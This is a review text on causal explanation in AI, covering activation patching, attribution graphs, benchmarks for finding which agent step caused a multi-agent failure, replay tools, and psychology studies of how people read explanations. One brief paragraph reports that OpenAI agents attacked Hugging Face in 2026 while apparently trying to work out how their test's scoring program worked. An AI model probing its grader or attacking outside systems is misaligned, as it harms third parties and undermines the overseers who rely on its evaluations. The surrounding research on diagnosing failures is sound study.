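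Patching can test whether a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, computes a + b first or b + c first. A researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but copies in the activations thought to hold the intermediate sum from a run on 4, 5 and 7. If those activations hold a + b, the copied sum is 9 and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If they hold b + c, the copied sum is 12 and the output should be 1 + 12 = 13. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and counts how often the output matches each prediction.

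The two models rarely match perfectly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that work on large networks aims in practice for approximate abstraction, which doesn't require the two models to agree in every case. An approximate account may still be useful, but someone explaining one output needs to know whether it is one on which the models disagree.

Attribution graphs, which map how one prompt led to one output, provide some of the best-known evidence that such accounts can work for language models. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic produced them for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing parts of the network with a more readable substitute. The substitute's components, called features, tend to respond to recognisable concepts, and each graph records which features were active and how strongly each contributed to later ones. When the model named Austin as the capital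 of the state containing Dallas, the graph included features for Texas between the question and the answer. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features in the original model, and it answered "Sacramento".

The second experiment matters more than the graph because the swap changed the model's own output in the way the explanation predicted. The graph describes only the substitute, which might reach the same answer in a different way. But the researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the Dallas example is better evidence that the method can succeed than that it usually does.

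There is also a theoretical objection. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched with any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, networks with random weights could not perform the task with John and Mary, yet they passed the test perfectly because the translation performed the computation that researchers would otherwise have credited to the network.

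Allowing only simple translations avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information in a simple form. The objection applies less to the Dallas experiment, because the California features came from the model's handling of other text and were not fitted to make the swap succeed. The objection does mean that a high rate of agreement is weak evidence unless the researcher also reports how flexible the translation was.

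Heimersheim and Nanda also note that some attention heads consistently make the right answer less likely. An account of the model's behavior that includes half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can therefore appear to explain all of the model's performance, or more. They consider this problem unsolved, and they limit any patching result to prompts like those the researcher tested.

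### The decisive error in an agent's run

An AI agent here means a language model that does a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code, and reading the results. Some systems divide the work among several agents. When a task fails, the developer wants to know which agent made the mistake that caused the failure, and when.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed an influential definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ′ be the run that results from replacing agent i's mistaken action at step t with a correct one. The mistake is a decisive error if

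Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. This method applies the but-for test to one step, so it has the same weakness.

Suppose an agent has to find the price of a hotel stay in euros. At step 3 it looks up the wrong dates, and at step 7 it uses the wrong exchange rate. Each mistake is enough to make the total wrong, so correcting only one of them doesn't fix it. Neither mistake is decisive, so the definition gives no answer for a run with two obvious errors.

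This assumes that the agent would still make the second mistake after someone corrected the first. Zhang and colleagues say that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting step 3 also corrects step 7, so step 3 becomes the decisive error. But harmless mistakes would then count as decisive too. If the agent had misspelt the hotel's name at step 1 and fixed it at step 2, correcting step 1 and everything after it would also produce the right total. The first mistake in a failed run would always be the decisive one, provided that the task was possible.

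*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the rest of the run "unfold accordingly" after the correction. An engineer can test this version by letting the agent continue. But the agent may repeat the exchange-rate mistake in some reruns and avoid it in others, so whether step 3 was decisive becomes a question of probability.

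*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats a run as a structural causal model, resamples one step at a time, and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. When steps interact, it divides the credit between them using Shapley values. If the agent reliably succeeds after both hotel mistakes are corrected and reliably fails otherwise, each correction gets half the credit. The tool's checks against known answers used synthetic data, so they don't show how well it works on real agents.

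### Naming the step by reading the record

To test whether language models can identify decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, with one failure from each. The other 58 failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and step in each failure. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

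The researchers then asked GPT-4o to do the same. It was best at naming the agent that made the mistake when it saw the whole record at once. It was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was best at naming the step when it saw the record one step at a time, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, barely better than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing.

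Newer models do considerably better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted several of them directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). Liao and colleagues built a more elaborate method, EMFA, around GPT-4o, an older model. EMFA traces how information passes between steps, selects up to four suspicious steps and asks the model which correction would have made the task succeed.

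| Percentage correct | Agent, algorithm-built systems | Step, algorithm-built systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The best models now find the labelled step in about half of the shorter runs and fewer than two fifths of the longer ones. Small differences in accuracy mean little because the test sets are small. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for Magentic-One are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, in which case Opus 4.8's lead over the other two models would be one run. Liao and colleagues claim the best published step accuracy, but their method beat the previous best on Magentic-One by 3.45 percentage points,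 or two runs out of 58. They also did not compare it with the newer models in the table.

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether seven small models contained information that their answers did not use. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the labelled step from a model's activations. For the largest model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the step in 47.6% of the algorithm-built runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that models contain more information about the failure than their answers show. But the probe was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model was not, so some of the gap may come from that training.

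An intervention gives better evidence. Zheng and colleagues identified one group of attention heads that tended to focus on the mistaken step and another that influenced the model's answer. When they passed the step selected using the first group to the second, Qwen 7B's accuracy rose to 30.2%. This shows that the model could use the information once it reached the second group. They still needed labelled runs to find the heads, but not to analyse a new failure.

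All these scores measure agreement with the experts, who read the records but did not rerun the systems. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that labels made this way cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. It cites a study in which agents often failed to check their work in successful runs too. The claim is slightly too strong, since a reader who sees an agent enter the wrong exchange rate can work out how the right one would have changed the total. But the effect of a correction is harder to work out from the record when it depends on how the agent would have reacted.

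METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, relied on records to investigate why OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded in August that the agents were trying to understand how the program scoring their test worked, but 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed.

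### Rerunning from the suspected step

To test a suspected cause, an engineer has to return the agent to the moment before the mistake. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SymTrace, a tool that records every reply an agent system receives from its language model and its tools. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the system and supplies the recorded replies, checking that each request matches the original. At the chosen step, it makes the change and lets the system continue with live replies.

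Their experiments show why the earlier steps have to stay fixed. They ran three agent systems on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures. Restarting a failed task from the beginning, with no advice, succeeded within three attempts in 6.9% of cases. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed, even though they had set the model to choose its most likely words. A changed outcome after a complete restart is therefore weak evidence of which step mattered.

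A rerun can also succeed by accident. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because the agents could not get the weather records. In an unguided rerun, they still could not get the records, but they guessed 30% from general knowledge, which happened to be the accepted answer.

Even when the earlier steps are held fixed, the later ones can vary by chance. Suppose an engineer corrects one action, reruns the agent from that point 20 times, and gets 14 successes. To tell whether the correction helped, she also needs to rerun the agent 20 times from the same point with the original action. If 5 of those runs succeed, the correction has raised the success rate from 25% to 70%, but if 13 succeed, it has made almost no difference. Even with 14 successes against 5, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is wide, at roughly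 17 to 73 percentage points.

If we treat the rates of 25% and 70% as exact, the usual bounds put the probability that the original action caused the recorded failure between 0.6 and about 0.93. More reruns would not narrow that range, because no rerun shows what would have happened with the same luck. The engineer could reuse the recorded random numbers, but once the text has changed, the same number may select an unrelated word.

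*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes this baseline in its scoring. A language model reads the record of a failed run and proposes one replacement action. Canale and Soulis restore the state before that step, apply the replacement and let the original agent finish the task five times. They do the same with the agent's own action, as a placebo, and subtract its success rate from the replacement's. The tasks take place in a simulated office of an online shop, so they can check that the replay reproduces every recorded observation exactly.

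They tested 13 models on 62 failures. When they restarted the runs at random steps without changing anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without a placebo, a useless diagnosis could have appeared to cause those successes. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

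One failed run involved refunds for late deliveries and an incomplete email to the customer. Seven models proposed a better email at step 43. All five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund. The two success rates with the original actions differed even though they came from neighbouring steps of the same run, which suggests that rates from five reruns can be noisy.

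Two other models generated an instruction at step 34 for the agent to look up a particular order. Three of five continuations succeeded with this change, compared with none of five without it. Correcting either step 34 or step 43 could therefore lead the agent to complete the task. Step 34 would be the decisive error under the rule of choosing the earliest, although the correction at step 43 worked more reliably. A benchmark that allows only one labelled step would count one of these useful diagnoses as wrong.

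Canale and Soulis checked how much this matters by treating the step that most other models chose as the correct label. GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first by that standard, but it ranked eighth by the success of its repairs. Repair is the better measure for a developer who wants the agent to finish its task. It is a less direct measure of cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, because a late action can make up for a much earlier mistake. For example, rewriting a bad final email lets the task succeed but doesn't show why the agent wrote it.

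They also found that explaining a failure and preventing one can require different skills. In a second test, models watched the runs as they happened, without knowing which would fail, and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate on the 62 failed runs by 45.2 points when it diagnosed them afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it watched them live. In the live test, it often intervened early by making the agent read another document, so the agent could still make the same mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference between them.

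## How people choose causes and read causal explanations

An engineer who replays a failed run may find that changing any one of several steps would have changed the outcome, as with steps 34 and 43 in the refund case. Someone who asks why the task failed usually wants to hear about only one or two of them. Psychologists have studied which causes people pick and what they conclude from the causes they are given. Their findings matter to XAI because a true explanation can still leave its reader with a false belief.

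### Why a list of causes is not enough

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications because he thought most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He argues that finding the causes of an event is different from explaining it to someone. A developer who lists every cause of a decision leaves the user to work out the explanation.

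One reason is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they do not mention the alternative. Suppose a lender uses the rule

refused = high debt AND unstable income,

and refuses an applicant who has both. Her sister has the same debt but a steady job, and got a loan. If the applicant wonders why the lender treated them differently, the answer is her income. If she compares herself with a colleague whose income is just as unstable but who has little debt, the answer is her debt. Both are but-for causes of the refusal, and which one she needs to hear about depends on whom she has in mind.

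The alternative can also affect whether people call something a cause. In an experiment by McCloy and Byrne (2002), people read about a runner who took a painkiller that causes fatigue and lost her race. They judged that the painkiller had made her lose if they knew of another one without that side effect, but gave it less weight if the other painkiller would also have tired her.

Miller also found that explanations are selective and social. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they are biased in which one or two causes they choose. A good explainer takes account of what the listener already believes, as Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation does.

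Miller adds that probabilities explain less effectively than causes. An applicant who hears that the lender refuses 80% of people like her will still want to know why. This supports Carloni and colleagues' view that causal reasoning is important to XAI, although Miller focused on everyday explanations of particular events rather than scientific ones.

### Which causes people pick

Kahneman and Tversky (1982) told people about a Mr Jones, who died when another driver ran a red light and hit his car. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had left work unusually early. When asked to complete a sentence beginning "If only", people mostly changed the route in the first version and the time in the second. Arriving at the junction a few seconds later would also have saved him, but people tend to imagine changing whatever was abnormal.

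People also tend to imagine undoing things that someone could have controlled. Girotto and colleagues (1991) described a man who was delayed several times on his way home and arrived too late to save his wife. People mostly imagined him not stopping at a bar, which he had chosen to do.

The order of events affects how people assign blame, even when it makes no difference to the result. Dale Miller and Gunasegaram (1990) described two people who would each win money if their coins landed the same way up. The first tossed heads and the second tossed tails. People found it easier to imagine the second toss coming out differently, and they expected the second player to be blamed more.

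These "if only" thoughts differ somewhat from judgements of cause. When Mandel and Lehman (1996) asked about a crash like Mr Jones's, people's "if only" thoughts were about how the victim could have avoided it, but their causal judgements were mainly about the other driver. In Lagnado and Channon (2008), people rated intentional actions as more causal than unintended actions or physical events, and later events in a chain as more causal than earlier ones, although the but-for test makes neither distinction.

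Kirfel and colleagues (2022) found that people prefer to cite an abnormal cause when the outcome required both a normal and an abnormal one, but a normal cause when either alone would have been enough. Suppose that high debt is common among applicants, while unstable incomes and missing documents are rare. Under the rule above, people would tend to cite the unstable income. Under the earlier rule, refused = high debt OR missing document, they would tend to cite the debt, so an applicant with both problems would not hear about the missing document.

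Because people prefer explanations that cite intentions, a user might also be satisfied with a statement about what a program "wanted", even if it identifies nothing an engineer could change. Miller cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so expect the kinds of explanation they would give for a person's behaviour.

### Imagining the event without its cause

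When people judge causes in a story, they have to guess what would have happened otherwise. Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, instead used colliding balls, whose paths most people can roughly predict. They propose that people judge whether something caused an outcome by imagining how the scene would have unfolded without it and comparing that with what happened.

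In a simple version, two balls collide, and ball A then either enters a gate or misses it. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023) used 18 of these scenes to test AI models. It also describes the original procedure, in which 14 people rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether ball A had entered the gate, and 13 others rated whether it would have done so without the collision.

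According to the model, people's causal ratings should follow

P(the outcome would have been different | ball B removed).

Since nobody can predict a ball's path exactly, the model adds random errors to the physics and runs the scene many times. Suppose ball A entered the gate after colliding with ball B, but misses it in 90 of 100 simulated runs without ball B. The model then predicts that people will strongly agree that ball B caused ball A to enter. If ball A misses in only 10 runs, it predicts that they will mostly disagree. The share of runs in which ball A misses is close to a probability of causation, except that the uncertainty is about a ball's path rather than the rain.

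In a preliminary study, people's causal ratings closely matched their counterfactual ratings. Gerstenberg and colleagues then made pairs of scenes. The balls moved identically in both scenes of a pair, but without the collision they would have moved differently in each. For example, an obstacle that a ball never touches can create this difference by blocking the path the ball would have taken without the collision. People gave very different causal ratings to the two scenes in a pair. This is strong evidence for the model, because a theory that considers only the actual movements cannot explain the different ratings.

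Like the but-for test, the simple comparison fails to count Suzy's throw as a cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. The full model therefore also includes whether a cause affected how the outcome happened, whether it was sufficient, and how robustly it led to the outcome. Changing Suzy's throw slightly would have changed how the bottle broke, but the same change to Billy's would not have. In an experiment with several possible causes, this model predicted people's ratings better than one based only on what actually happened.

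*The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015) reports that noisy simulations fitted people's answers in several other studies of colliding balls. But it also describes a related task in which the layout alone sometimes determined the answer. In those cases, people responded much sooner than the simulation model predicted, apparently because they had found a shortcut.

Unlike someone watching balls collide, a loan applicant has no good way to simulate what would have happened if her application had been different, because she has never seen the program. A counterfactual explanation gives her one result of such a simulation.

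### Do people prefer fewer causes?

Lombrozo (2007) asked people to explain why a patient had two symptoms, which could have come from a single disease or from two diseases causing one symptom each. People tended to find the single disease more satisfying. *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper urging XAI researchers to use the social sciences, emphasises her finding that people disproportionately favour simpler explanations, even over likelier ones. For example, if 1% of patients have the single disease and 20% have each of the other two, independently, then 4% have both of the others, and the two-disease explanation is about four times as likely.

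Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, found little sign of this preference. They asked 221 students to act as doctors and estimate how likely a diagnosis was. The students knew how common each invented disease, or pair of diseases, was. The number of diseases in the diagnosis had no significant effect on their estimates. The estimates depended on whether the diagnosis explained one observed symptom or two, and whether it implied a symptom that the doctor could not check. The effect sizes were 0.20 to 0.55 for these two factors and below 0.01 for the number of diseases.

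In a second experiment, 211 students first read a neutral description of both features. The number of diseases then had a small effect (between 0.008 and 0.033), though in one of the three versions it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Carloni and colleagues reverse these findings, reporting that the number of causes had the greater impact.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Lombrozo's participants chose the most satisfying explanation, while the students estimated a probability and already knew how often the two diseases occurred together. Shimojo and colleagues suggest that people rely on simplicity mainly when they lack such information.

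When Zemla and colleagues (2017) asked everyday questions, such as why China's population was rising despite the one-child policy, people preferred explanations that gave several reasons. They also seemed to assume that the reasons were true, even when they were not. Developers therefore cannot assume that users will prefer the shortest explanation or notice a false cause in a longer one.

### Reading a prediction's causes as the world's

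People who read a counterfactual explanation may conclude that the change it mentions would alter the real outcome as well as the program's output. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports two experiments that tested this with 364 participants in total, all native English speakers living in the UK or Ireland.

In the first experiment, 93 people advised an imaginary friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Thirty of them heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 saw this prediction and a counterfactual explanation for each of nine factors. One explanation was that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000. Some factors were plausible causes of a high salary, such as an advanced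 degree. Others were probably irrelevant, such as the plant, or more likely to be effects of one, such as renting a penthouse.

For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they expected people with that factor to earn more, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend it to Tom to raise his salary. Tešić and Hahn used the recommendations to measure causal beliefs.

People who read the explanations gave higher recommendation ratings than either other group. Yet their expectations about who earned more did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.36). Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed people's causal beliefs and not just their views about what predicts salary. The effect on ratings was small (η² = 0.03, or about 3% of the variation). It was not significant for the degree or for working in the public or private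 sector, which people already rated highly.

The second experiment had 271 new participants in six groups of 44 to 46. It repeated the three conditions, each with and without a warning that correlation does not imply causation. For people who read explanations, the warning added that the explanations described correlations the system had found, not what raises salaries. The table gives p-values for differences in recommendations, taken from an appendix to the preprint. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

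| Groups compared | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2, no warning | Experiment 2, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI and prediction only | 0.74 | < 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Prediction only and prediction with explanations | < 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| No AI and prediction with explanations | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.002 |

The warning reduced the recommendation ratings of people who read explanations (p = 0.01), bringing them to about the level of people who saw only the prediction. In this experiment, unlike the first, the prediction alone also raised ratings above those of people who heard nothing about AI, and the warning did not significantly reduce that effect (p = 0.39).

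Tešić and Hahn call the change in beliefs unjustified, which seems right for a plant or a penthouse. Their evidence that the change had nothing to do with prediction is weaker. Unlike the prediction-only group, people who read the explanations learned that each factor could reverse the system's output by itself. The two groups' expectations did not differ significantly, but this does not prove that they found the factors equally predictive. The participants were also advising an imaginary friend, so the experiments do not show what they would do with their own money.

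The same warning would be misleading for a program that makes the decision itself, as a bank's program may. It would be better to tell users whether the explanation covers only the program's output or also the outcome they care about.

### Satisfaction, understanding and decisions

Many user studies ask people which explanations they like. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), participants ranked seven explanations of an automated system's decisions. For every type of explanation, they preferred versions generated by causal reasoning to those generated by rules of thumb. But the rules of thumb sometimes produced explanations that made no sense, which may account for part of the preference.

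Taschdjian (2020), in *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?*, ran a pilot study with 120 people recruited online. A robot had folded a shirt that was inside out, presumably because it could not see the label. Each participant saw one type of explanation in three forms and chose the best form. These are the numbers who chose each:

| Type of explanation | Text | Images | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive ("your other shirts have a label") | 25 | 12 | 4 |
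| Causal ("I didn't see a label") | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Examples of earlier shirts | 21 | 11 | 9 |

In the pilot, text was the most popular form for all three types of explanation, and nobody chose between causal explanations and other types. The pilot therefore doesn't support the claim Carloni and colleagues cite it for, that people preferred causal explanations to other types only as charts and liked them least as text. Charts did relatively well for causal explanations, but a chi-squared test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.15, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

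The explanations people prefer may not be the most useful to them. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) tested explanations of how a car chose its actions, and found that participants preferred explanations that led to worse performance on the task. Warren and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of a system that predicted whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Some participants read causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank many units, while others read counterfactual ones, such as that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk fewer. The counterfactual explanations produced more satisfaction and trust, but both kinds were equally good at helping people predict the system's answers.

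People often misjudge how well they understand things. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips and helicopters. The ratings fell after people tried to explain, step by step, how the devices worked. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation has helped users understand an AI system should therefore ask them to predict the system's output or make a decision.

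Celar and Byrne (2023) found that counterfactual explanations brought people's own choices about driving closer to the system's recommendations than causal explanations did. This is an improvement only when the recommendations are right. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes evidence that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on AI predictions, even incorrect ones. A fair test of causal explanations would have to include wrong predictions and count how often users rejected them.

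### Short explanations and complete ones

Advocates of short explanations can point to the drawbacks of long ones. In a study of 100 people, which the 2025 review also describes, Narayanan and colleagues (2018) found that longer explanations with more ideas to keep in mind made people slower and less satisfied. A complete list of causes might also make it harder for an applicant to notice the one they could change.

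One reason to want complete explanations is that whoever decides what to leave out may be dishonest, like the bank in Baron's example, which would leave out race. Omissions can also make a true explanation less convincing. In an experiment by Byrne (1989), people read that if there was a lightning storm there was a forest fire, and that there had been a storm. Most concluded that there had been a fire, but far fewer did so if they had also read that a fire depended on dry leaves. Similarly, a driver who had just eaten a large meal may doubt the explanation that six units of alcohol put her over the limit if it doesn't mention food.

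How complete an explanation should be depends on what the reader will do with it. An auditor looking for discrimination needs every cause of the decision and can spend time on a long list. A loan applicant with high debt and a missing document needs to hear about both, but not about the lender's whole model. People would find it most natural to cite only the debt, but that explanation would leave out the missing document.

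A conversation could supply what a short explanation leaves out. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) found that non-experts were unhappy with fixed explanations and wanted to ask questions in ordinary language. If the lender mentions only the applicant's debt, the applicant can ask whether paying it off would have been enough. The lender can then rerun its program with a lower debt, see that the result is still a refusal, and tell her about the missing document.
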